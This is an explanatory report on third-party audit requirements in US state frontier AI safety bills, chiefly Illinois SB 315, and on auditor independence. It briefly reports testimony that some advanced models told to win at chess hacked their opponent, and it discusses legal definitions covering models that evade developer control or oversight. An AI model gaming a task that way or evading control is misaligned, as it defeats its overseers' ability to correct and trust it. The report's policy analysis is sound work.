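# Third-Party Audit Requirements in US State Frontier AI Safety Bills

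## What the bills require and the terms they use

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train "frontier" models, the general-purpose AI models that take the most computing power to build. The large companies among them must publish and follow a document explaining how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. From 2028 they must also hire an independent third party each year to check whether they have complied.

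Long stretches of the Illinois text match earlier frontier AI laws in California and New York word for word. The main thing Illinois added is the audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes it as a significant new obligation "with no analog in California or New York law". Two bills from 2025 also contain audit clauses, though neither has become law: Illinois HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), and Michigan HB 4668, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (Michigan Legislature, 2025).

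Under all of these texts, a developer writes its own safety rules, publishes them, and faces penalties if it breaks them. The state does not tell it how to make a model safe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the California law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. The law also gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. An audit clause gives part of that verification to a private body that the developer hires.

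### The safety protocol

Every bill centres on a safety protocol, a developer's written account of how it tests for severe risks and limits them. HB 3506 and HB 4668 call it a "safety and security protocol"; SB 315 and the California and New York laws call it a "frontier AI framework". The definitions are nearly interchangeable. HB 4668 gives a fairly concrete list of twelve items that the developer's protocol must describe "in detail" where they apply.

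The risk threshold item requires the developer to state the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, justify that level if it can, and explain what it will do once a model passes it. A threshold might be a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent. The testing item covers the procedures for investigating such risks. These procedures must account for the possibility that a model evades its developer's control, or that someone misuses the model, modifies it, runs it with more computing power or uses it to build another one.

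The protocol must also set out how the developer decides whether, and in what form, to deploy a model that poses a severe risk. The bills define deployment differently. HB 4668 includes a company's own use of a model, except where development or testing reasonably requires it. SB 315 uses the word only for giving outsiders access and covers internal use separately. Fourth, the protocol must describe physical, digital and organizational protections against insiders or outsiders who might gain access to a model without permission. Last, it must set out how the developer will respond if a disaster happens or is about to.

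None of these items includes a number. The developer picks its own thresholds and tests, so two companies could both comply with HB 4668 with quite different thresholds. The same is true of SB 315, whose ten items cover similar subjects. SB 315 also covers some subjects that Michigan's list lacks, such as how the developer takes account of national and international standards, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the company's oversight. A developer may also rewrite its protocol. Under SB 315, it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification.

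The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, includes a finding that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety protocols, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares nine schemes for governing frontier AI, including six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. It found a duty or commitment to have a safety protocol in all nine.

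### Catastrophic risk

The protocols concern only catastrophic risks. SB 315 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

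SB 315 excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model, and it does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. The definition also excludes discrimination, privacy breaches and everyday fraud.

The two older bills use the term "critical risk" and set the threshold for human harm at more than 100 people. HB 3506 requires a risk that is "foreseeable and non-trivial", which on its face is a lower standard than "material". Its list of incidents includes a model evading control, which the Michigan list omits, although the Michigan bill's testing item mentions the possibility. If a person causes the harm with a model's help, both bills count it only if the developer's activities made it substantially easier or more likely.

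The text of the Michigan bill, which is authoritative, sets the damage figure at $1 billion, but some published accounts give a different number. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), a staff summary for members of the Michigan House, gives $1.0 million, and some press reports give $100 million.

### Large developers

Each bill has its own test for which companies are big enough to be covered. The older bills use the cost of the computing that went into training, at the market price of renting it from a cloud provider. SB 315 uses the number of operations (elementary calculations, such as one multiplication), with a threshold of 10^26, and adds a revenue test. The count includes later training that the developer applies to an existing model.

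| Bill | Harm that makes a risk catastrophic | Developers the bill covers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3506 | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Any that has trained at least one model with computing worth $100 million or more |
| Michigan HB 4668 | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Any that has developed a model with computing worth $5 million or more, and also, within the past 12 months, one or more models with computing worth $100 million or more in total |
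| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |

These tests cover different companies. HB 3506 would cover a company that trained one $150 million model two years ago and has done only small training runs since, but HB 4668 would not. The reverse is true for a company that trained ten $15 million models in the past year. Neither cost figure matters under SB 315. Under that bill, a start-up with a model above the computing threshold but revenue below $500 million is a "frontier developer" but not a "large" one. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it doesn't need a safety protocol or an audit.

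It is hard to say which developers are over SB 315's threshold today. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, found only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, which would leave Anthropic out. The count includes only models that someone has made an estimate for, so it is probably too low.

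### Reports, evaluations, audits and inspections

People who write about these bills often confuse four activities. The differences are clearer in an example where a developer's protocol commits it to testing every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons and withholding any model that exceeds a certain threshold.

The developer's own report is its published account of what it did and found. SB 315 requires a transparency report with each new model, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results. HB 4668 requires a report at least every 90 days. The developer must not make materially false statements in these reports, but nobody outside the company has to examine the evidence before publication.

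A model evaluation tests the model itself. Researchers give the model tasks related to biological weapons and measure how far it gets, or how much further a person gets with its help. A developer can run evaluations with its own staff or bring in outside experts. Evaluations by outside experts are usually called "third-party evaluations".

An auditor goes through the company's records to check whether it ran the promised test before release and whether it held back a model that crossed the threshold. SB 315 uses the phrase "independent audit of compliance". California has since adopted a similar definition in two September 2026 laws on AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. One of them, SB 813, sets up a scheme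 for approving organizations that assess AI, which the California Senate describes as a "voluntary flexible framework".

An audit checks whether a developer followed its safety protocol, while an evaluation tests the model itself. A developer can therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model if its protocol was lax, or fail one with a harmless model because someone skipped a test.

The bills provide for little state inspection, meaning direct examination by public officials. HB 3506 and HB 4668 would let the attorney general see, on request, the unredacted version of any document the developer had published with redactions. None of the three bills provides for state officials to test a model. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release.

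The audit clauses in SB 315 and HB 4668 concern the company's compliance, and neither requires the auditor to test a model. Even careful sources confuse these audits with model evaluations. The Washington Examiner wrote that the Illinois law enables "independent inspections of AI systems", and CSIS discusses the audit duties in both bills under the heading of third-party model evaluations.

### California and New York

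California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its protocol how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to state in its transparency reports how far third-party evaluators were involved. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in the amended text before the New York State Senate (2026), has nearly identical wording. These clauses require disclosure, and CSIS reads them as leaving the use of third parties optional, so a developer that used none would break no rule as long as it disclosed this. SB 315 repeats both clauses and adds a separate audit requirement, with a penalty for skipping the audit.

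In each of these states, enforcement falls mainly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Under SB 315, only the attorney general may sue for civil penalties, whether for a missing audit or a broken protocol. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

An audit requirement means little unless the bill specifies who may act as auditor, what standard the auditor measures the developer against, what kind of conclusion the auditor must reach, and who may see that conclusion.

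## Which bills had an audit clause and what became of them

Legislators in other states tried to make AI developers hire an auditor before Illinois did. Since 2024, at least eight bills in four states have contained an audit clause. Five have not become law, and two became law only after legislators removed the clause. Illinois's SB 315 is the only one that a governor has signed with the clause still in it.

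| Bill | Sponsor | Audit clause | Furthest stage | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Yearly audits from 2026 | Passed both houses | Dead since the governor's veto in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, A6453/S6953 (2025) | Assemblymember Alex Bores (D) | Outside auditors and yearly reports, in the introduced text only | Signed 19 December 2025 | Law without an audit duty, effective 2027 |
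| Illinois HB 3506 (2025) | Rep. Daniel Didech (D) | An audit at least once every calendar year | Second reading in the House | In the House Rules Committee since 11 April 2025; lapses in January 2027 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Sen. Scott Wiener (D) | Yearly audits from 2030, added in July 2025 and cut in September | Signed September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 without an audit duty |
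| Michigan HB 4668 (2025) | Rep. Sarah Lightner (R) | Third-party audits | Judiciary Committee reported it, 10–0 | In a House committee; lapses when the session ends this month |
| Illinois HB 4705 (2026) | Rep. Daniel Didech (D) | Audits of large developers, in an act effective 2027 | Assigned to a House committee | In the House Rules Committee since 27 March 2026; lapses in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3261 (2026) | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen (D) | Same as HB 4705 | Sent to a Senate panel on AI and social media | Not enacted; lapses in January 2027 |
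| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen (D); Rep. Daniel Didech (D) in the House | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed July 2026 | Public Act 104-0538, effective 1 January 2027 |

### SB 1047 and the California veto

The forerunner was SB 1047, which Wiener carried through the California Legislature in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's next bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model and to keep the ability to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, and outside auditors would have checked the work. The bill would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

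The auditor in SB 1047 would have worked alongside a specialist regulator. None of the later audit bills created a regulator on that scale, so in those bills the auditor was often the only outsider with a routine reason to look at a developer's records.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The passage the committee quotes contains no objection to audits as such.

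He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025, less than a year after the veto. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an update from a firm that tracks state legislation, notes that the group recommended third-party audits.

### New York drops the clause before passage

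In New York, Bores introduced the RAISE Act with a memo calling for AI labs to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flagged risks, and disclose major security incidents. For the third-party review, the bill as introduced required large developers to retain auditors to verify compliance, with yearly reports to the attorney general.

Legislators removed the audit requirement by amendment before passing the bill in June 2025. They also removed the whistleblower protections because, Bores said, existing New York labor law already covered most of the conduct. MultiState gives no reason for the removal of the audit requirement.

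Governor Kathy Hochul was therefore not responsible for the loss of the audit, although she changed much of the rest of the bill. New York governors can negotiate chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislative leaders introduce a second bill with the agreed changes. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its whole text with California's law. She and Bores compromised, and she signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. Legislators introduced the changes as A9449 in January 2026.

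The compromise removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Bores kept some provisions that California lacks, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents (California allows 15 days). The compromise did not restore the audit requirement. The amended text requires a developer only to describe how it uses third parties, and MultiState states that the final version has no audit requirement. One press report mistakenly says that New York requires a single audit of each developer.

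The final act might still allow an audit requirement to return through regulation. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers. The department may adopt regulations to implement the law and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". Under that wording, it could probably make developers publish more about any outside review they commission. Its power to make them commission one is much less clear, because hiring an auditor is neither reporting nor publication. The department would have to rely on its general power to implement the act, and a developer could fairly argue that the legislature had considered an audit duty and deleted it.

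### Illinois HB 3506

Didech filed the first Illinois audit bill, HB 3506, on 7 February 2025. It required a developer to retain a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once every calendar year to report on whether the developer had complied with its own protocol.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's official status page, *HB3506* (2025), the bill moved quickly and then stopped. On 20 March 2025 the House committee on cybersecurity, data analytics and IT adopted an amendment that limited the duties to a "large developer" and specified how employees could enforce the whistleblower protections. The committee then approved the bill by only 7 votes to 4, but fourteen months later the whole House voted unanimously on the same subject.

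The bill had its second reading on 26 March, and Didech filed a further amendment on 8 April. On 11 April the bill went back to the Rules Committee under Rule 19(a), the House rule for bills that miss a deadline. The full House never voted on it. Another representative became a co-sponsor in January 2026, but by then Didech was about to file a different bill.

### SB 53 gains an audit and loses it

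Wiener's second bill, SB 53, took the opposite approach to SB 1047. The Assembly committee's analysis calls it "light-touch" because it relied on disclosure and set no standard for developers to meet. The Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The bill did not require developers to use third parties, but the version of 8 July 2025 required them to explain how far they used third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If a contractor did assess a model, the developer had to publish the results, the access it gave the contractor before release, and any limits it placed on the work.

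At a hearing on 16 July 2025, the Assembly's privacy committee proposed amendments to the bill, including one that would require developers to undergo annual third-party audits of their compliance with their own protocols. The analysis presents this requirement as a way to carry out the working group's recommendations. The audits would start in 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. A company covered by the law in 2026 would have had four years without a required audit, during which it might release several generations of models.

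The analysis lists Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as sponsors of the bill, and groups such as TechEquity Action and Common Sense Media as supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade organizations opposed it unless amended. These positions are weak evidence of the groups' views on the audit clause, because the groups took them when the bill did not yet contain one.

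Legislators removed the audit clause before their final votes in September 2025, less than two months after adding it, and Newsom signed the bill later that month. California's September 2026 laws on AI auditors, including the voluntary scheme in SB 813, do not require frontier developers to hire one.

### Michigan HB 4668

Unlike the others, Michigan's HB 4668 has a Republican sponsor, Sarah Lightner. She introduced it on 24 June 2025, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee, which she chairs. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described the bill as having support from both parties but poor prospects, an assessment that has proved roughly accurate.

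The committee heard testimony on 10 September 2025. Anna Liz Nichols of the news site Michigan Advance reports on two witnesses in favour. Daniel Kroth of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment said that some advanced models, when told to win at chess, had hacked their opponent. He asked the committee to imagine the same behaviour in health care or industrial control systems. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind SB 53, said that the largest companies already had safety protocols but that growing competition would tempt them to cut corners, so he wanted a mandate. In Nichols's account, both men argued for the protocols, and neither discussed who should check them.

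Business groups objected to the whole bill. Michigan Chamber's *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025) called its requirements "overly burdensome and impractical" and warned of a patchwork of conflicting state rules. The Mackinac Center (2025), a free-market think tank in Michigan, listed the third-party audits among the bill's burdens and predicted that it would drive AI development out of the state, likely to China or other Asian economies.

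The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) records that the Judiciary Committee still voted 10 to 0 to report HB 4668, with the recommendation that it go to the Committee on Communications and Technology. This was a weaker endorsement than the committee gave another bill reported the same day, which it recommended that the House pass.

The Communications and Technology Committee held the bill for a week, until 18 September, when the House discharged it and sent it to Regulatory Reform (MichiganVotes, *2025 House Bill 4668*, 2025). It stayed there until 19 March 2026, when it went back to Communications and Technology, according to the legislative tracker LegiList (*HB 4668*). LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* gives the same date and lists no later action.

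HB 4668 is very likely to lapse within weeks. Under Article IV of Michigan's constitution, unfinished bills carry over from the odd-numbered year of a legislature to the even-numbered year, so HB 4668 survived the end of 2025. Bills do not carry over to the next legislature, however. Unless both houses pass it before their final adjournment this month, a member will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

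### Child protection and audits in Illinois, early 2026

After HB 3506 stalled, its sponsor, Didech, filed a bill combining public safety and child protection on 29 January 2026. This was HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Edly-Allen filed a Senate version, SB 3261, on 3 February. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705* (2026) and *SB3261* (2026) have identical synopses.

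The act would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a "public safety and child protection plan". The attorney general would have run a channel for companies and the public to report safety incidents, and could also have made rules. Only large frontier developers would have needed audits. A company that ran a popular chatbot on somebody else's model would have needed a plan to protect children, but no outside audit of whether it followed the plan.

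Neither synopsis explains why the sponsors joined the two subjects. Chatbots were an obvious topic to include in 2026, when MultiState expected them to be a major focus for state legislators, and a bill about children can attract members who have no view on AI-assisted weapons. Seven senators, including the Republican Sue Rezin, signed on to SB 3261 in two days at the end of February. Ten representatives added their names to HB 4705 on 8 May, although it had gone back to the Rules Committee on 27 March.

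Meanwhile, the Senate had two other frontier AI bills before it. Edly-Allen had filed one, SB 3312, on the same day as SB 3261. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), this *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely followed the California model, including a consortium for a public cloud computing resource called ILCompute. Its synopsis mentions no audit, whereas SB 3261 had an audit clause.

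Senator Bill Cunningham, another Democrat, filed the third bill in the Illinois General Assembly. *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by European Union safety requirements, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill gives auditors no role.

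On 18 February all three Senate bills went to the same panel, on AI and social media. SB 3312 and SB 3444 were still pending when their last deadline passed, and on 22 May the Senate sent both back to its Assignments Committee. The Senate had passed SB 315 the day before, so the two bills no longer mattered.

### How SB 315 became the audit law

SB 315 did not concern AI for its first fifteen months. Illinois Senate President Don Harmon filed it on 24 January 2025, and according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement was introduced*, it proposed only technical changes to the state's Predatory Loan Prevention Act. Illinois leaders file many such "shell" bills early in a session so that members can add substantive text later.

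A shell saves time because the Illinois constitution requires each house to read a bill by title on three different days, and a shell can complete the early readings while it is still empty. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives the full sequence. The Senate Executive Committee approved the loan bill 11 to 0 in March 2025, and it had its second reading the next day. It then sat in the Assignments Committee for more than a year, until the committee released it on 7 May 2026, one step short of a final Senate vote.

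Edly-Allen filed the first replacement text on 11 May. The Illinois General Assembly's first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) replaced the entire loan bill with a frontier AI law under the title of her own SB 3312. This time the law had an audit clause, which was fairly short. From 1 January 2027, a large developer would hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, following "best practices". The auditor would see unredacted materials as necessary and report any noncompliance it found. State officials could ask for the report and would receive it with only the redactions federal law required. The amendment set no rules on the auditor's qualifications or financial ties to the company.

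Eight days later Edly-Allen filed a second amendment that again replaced the whole bill, and Illinois enacted its audit clause. The amendment delayed the first audits and the duty to have a safety protocol by a year, to 1 January 2028. Several of its other changes made the audit more demanding. The auditor now has to show competence and have worked with people who know frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The report must set out the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

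The rewrite also helped developers considerably. They may restrict how an auditor handles their documents, for instance by forbidding copies or requiring the auditor to read everything on their premises. The auditor reports "material deviations" instead of any noncompliance, as in the first version, and gives a view on whether the developer has "substantially complied". State officials will get the report with the developer's redactions, whereas the first version would have given them a nearly complete copy. The amendment also exempted auditors' working papers from the state's freedom of information law.

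The second version does more to ensure the quality of the auditor, while the first does more to get information to the government. The second also added a yearly disclosure statement and a fee for large developers, which brought Illinois closer to New York. It changed when a company could comply with federal rules instead of the state's, requiring that the federal rules themselves mandate independent audits.

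The third and fourth amendments were small and left the audit clause unchanged. The third removed a sentence that stopped some local governments from regulating AI disclosures in commercial messages to consumers. The fourth removed sentences about who counts as the developer when an unrelated company modifies a model.

The Senate Executive Committee had backed the first amendment 13 to 0 on 13 May. It also backed the second 13 to 0, with Harmon and Cunningham voting for it, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 315* (2026). On 21 May the full Senate adopted all four amendments and passed the bill 52 to 5.

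In the House, Speaker Emanuel "Chris" Welch became the bill's chief sponsor and transferred that role to Didech the same day. The only House vote that divided members was on a procedural motion on 25 May to suspend a House rule for the bill, which carried 66 to 29. The House Executive Committee approved the bill 12 to 0 on 26 May, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May.

Sources disagree on when the legislature finished passing the bill. Press reports used the date of the House vote, while the Senate's record has the bill passing both houses on 29 May. The dates differ because Didech filed a motion to reconsider on the day of the House vote and withdrew it on 29 May, according to LegiScan. The General Assembly sent the bill to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates his signature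 to 6 July and Latham & Watkins to 7 July, but the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 either way.

### Why the clause survived in Illinois

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* suggests that Illinois adopted audits partly because it went third. SB 315 otherwise largely copies the California and New York laws, so most of it required things companies already had to do or soon would. Wiener and Bores had asked legislators to accept audits and all the other requirements at once, but by May 2026 the audit was the only large item left to debate.

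OpenAI's support for matching state laws also mattered. MultiState reports that the company has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism," in which states adopt matching laws that together serve the purpose of a federal one. The same update says that "a key voice in the debate had a sudden change of heart" and explicitly backed the Illinois effort, probably referring to OpenAI.

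MultiState describes OpenAI as endorsing the framework that the three states share, which does not include the audit. OpenAI may have accepted the audit to get a third state with that framework, or it may have been content with the audit once the second amendment softened it. Some of the industry was less happy. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, in *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, said the audit "remains contentious among some industry groups".

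The Senate Executive Committee approved the first, stricter version 13 to 0, so the sponsor did not need the second amendment to win over the committee. She was more likely responding to people outside it, such as developers or the governor's office. The amendment's confidentiality rules, wider redactions and extra year support this reading, since they all deal with things a developer's lawyers would worry about. This is an inference from the timing and the text, and the official record does not show who requested the changes.

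SB 53 would have delayed audits until 2030 but still lost its audit requirement, so a delay alone would not have been enough to keep one. Illinois gave companies less time, about a year and a half from passage. MultiState sees this period as a chance for the AI safety community to build the auditing expertise that the law will need.

Legislative leaders did more for SB 315 than for any of the earlier Illinois bills. The Senate president supplied the shell bill, and the Speaker was briefly its chief House sponsor. On 27 May the Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, joined as chief co-sponsors. So did Cunningham, whose own SB 3444 would have given developers a liability shield without requiring an auditor. LegiScan's summary of SB 315 lists no such shield, but it does list a bar on private lawsuits under the act. By contrast, HB 3506, which had the same House sponsor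 and much the same audit requirement, received only a 7 to 4 vote in committee.

The sponsors' public case hardly mentioned auditors. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen compared AI to the "Wild Wild West" and spoke of putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe. Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Didech on "the most catastrophic risks that advanced AI systems pose to public safety" and says that legislators modelled the bill on the California and New York laws and hoped to advance a national standard. A member who heard only this would have thought of SB 315 as the third copy of a familiar law, and that impression may have helped the audit clause more than anything else its supporters could have said.

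The Michigan bill came before either of the laws that Illinois copied and set its own thresholds for which developers it covered, so the Michigan Chamber could plausibly complain of a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors of SB 315 could answer that complaint by pointing to the definitions their bill shared with the earlier laws.

Advocates may now have less need to pass audit requirements in other states. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary, SB 315 applies to any frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a model even partly in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws to work as a national standard because developers offer their models nationwide. If that is right, Illinois law will require a company based in San Francisco to hire an auditor to check its compliance with duties that California wrote first, though California removed the audit requirement from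 its own bill.

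## Who may act as auditor

Under all three audit clauses, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, but the clauses differ in whom it may choose. An auditor should be independent, so that it has no reason to hide problems, and competent enough to find them. The Illinois law covers independence in far more detail than the two earlier bills, but its competence rule is looser in one respect.

### Independence

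HB 3506 and HB 4668 both require a "reputable" third-party auditor, but neither defines the word. Both would let a developer hire a reputable firm that owns shares in the developer. The sponsor of HB 3506 rewrote the bill twice in 2025, but the auditor rules are the same in the March version (Illinois General Assembly, *Amendment to House Bill 3506*, 2025) and the April version.

Michigan's list of what a developer's protocol must describe, as the Michigan Legislature published it, ends with any other role that "a financially disinterested third party" plays in the developer's risk management. HB 3506 has a nearly identical item. Yet both bills would require the auditor only to be reputable. Courts often treat such a difference in wording within one statute as deliberate, so a developer could argue that an auditor with a financial stake is acceptable.

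As enacted, Illinois SB 315 bans financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as pay that depends on the audit's result. The audit report must list the people who worked on it, disclose any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the auditor manages conflicts.

The act does not define "financial interest" or "independent". It defines "affiliate" to cover parent companies and subsidiaries, but the ban on financial interests does not use that term. If a developer's parent company owned a quarter of an audit firm, the firm could argue that the ban did not apply. A court might well reject that argument, because the audit must also be "independent".

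The disclosure duty is also narrow, covering only the conflicts of the people on the audit team. An organization does not have to disclose its own conflicts, such as drawing a third of its income from the developer, though an honest auditor would probably mention them when explaining its procedures.

The act penalizes only the developer, even if an auditor hides a conflict of interest. If a developer hires an auditor with a forbidden interest, the attorney general could argue that the developer has failed to obtain the audit the law requires.

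*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the fullest proposal for keeping such auditors independent, and its recommendations go well beyond the Illinois law. Its 48 authors work at AI safety groups, universities, insurers and testing firms.

| Safeguard | HB 3506 and HB 4668 | SB 315 | Recommendation of Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial stakes | No rule | Neither side may have an interest in the other; audit staff disclose their conflicts | Lead auditors hold no direct shares in the developer; everyone else discloses theirs |
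| Pay that depends on the result | No rule | Banned | Banned, but the ban is not enough |
| Choice of auditor | Developer chooses | Developer chooses | Move towards payment models that end the auditor's dependence on the developer |
| Share of income from one client | No rule | No rule | No material dependence on any one client |
| Other paid work for the developer | No rule | No rule | Strict separation of auditing from consulting |
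| Moves between auditor and developer | No rule | No rule | Waiting periods in both directions |
| Years one auditor may serve | No limit | No limit | No fixed limit, but a broad pool in place of a few repeat auditors |

The developer's freedom to choose its auditor probably matters most. Brundage and colleagues note that even an auditor with a fixed fee may think that next year's contract, or continued access to the company, depends on a favourable report. They add that letting companies pick their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, but the Illinois law makes no such progress, since the developer hires an auditor afresh every year.

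Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an alternative, in which frontier developers pay into a common "AI Assessment Fund". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, would recruit the founding members and contribute the first money. The Illinois law would not obviously prevent developers from paying their auditors this way, as long as each developer still retained an auditor. But the fund would help little if each developer still chose which auditor its contribution paid for.

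The lack of a limit on how long an auditor may serve is easier to defend. A firm that returns every year may grow too comfortable with the client, but it also learns where the records are. With few qualified firms, a rule requiring a new auditor every five years could leave a developer unable to find one.

The lack of a rule on other paid work is harder to justify. A firm could audit a developer and later sell it a much larger consulting contract. The Illinois ban covers "any payment", so it would prohibit a consulting contract that the developer openly promised in return for a clean report, but an unspoken understanding would be almost impossible to prove.

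### Hard cases under the Illinois rule

METR, a non-profit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, takes no money from AI companies but uses their models for free, through what it calls "significant free tokens". Its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several companies provided this access for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

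A financial interest in a company usually means something like shares, a loan or a claim on its profits. Free use of its product isn't one of these, so METR would probably pass. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) take a stricter view. They write that many evaluation labs have research relationships with the companies they would examine, which they call "the one arrangement the statute forbids". The statute forbids financial interests, though, and a research relationship need not involve one. They also co-founded an AI assurance company, AIQA Global, which could compete with those labs for the work.

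It is still fair to worry that a developer could damage an evaluator's whole research programme by ending the evaluator's free access, and lose nothing by doing so. METR's policy is to disclose, in the relevant report, any conflict of interest it cannot remove. This is a stronger commitment than the Illinois law requires for an organization's conflicts.

A firm might spend 2027 drafting a developer's protocol and designing the controls that enforce it, then bid for the 2028 audit. Once the developer has paid the consulting bill, the firm has no obvious financial interest in the developer. The conflict is mild where the audit checks what the developer did after the consultants left. But the report must also contain "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, which would require the firm to assess controls it designed.

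The law might exclude the firm in another way, by requiring audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". Restrictions on non-audit services are common in financial auditing. The firm could take the job if the phrase refers only to how auditors gather and weigh evidence, but not if it also brings in accountants' independence rules.

METR is a milder version of this case. It prototyped the approach of tying a developer's safeguards to measured capabilities, and it notes that many developers have since adopted policies based on that approach. As an auditor, it would judge whether companies follow a type of document it helped invent, though no fee was at stake.

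A non-profit auditor could be funded by a developer's shareholders. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. Its co-founder Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI. His *The Launch of AVERI* lists several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies among its donors, and says that no donor provides most of its money. Many people who have worked at these companies own shares in them.

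The Illinois ban almost certainly does not cover donations to a non-profit auditor from people who own part of the developer. A non-profit has no owners, so the developer cannot hold a stake in it, and a donor's stake in the developer does not belong to the non-profit. That would change if a donor gave the non-profit shares in the developer and it kept them. METR used to accept donations from AI company employees below the level of senior decision-makers, according to Barnes, and now refuses them from any frontier AI company employee.

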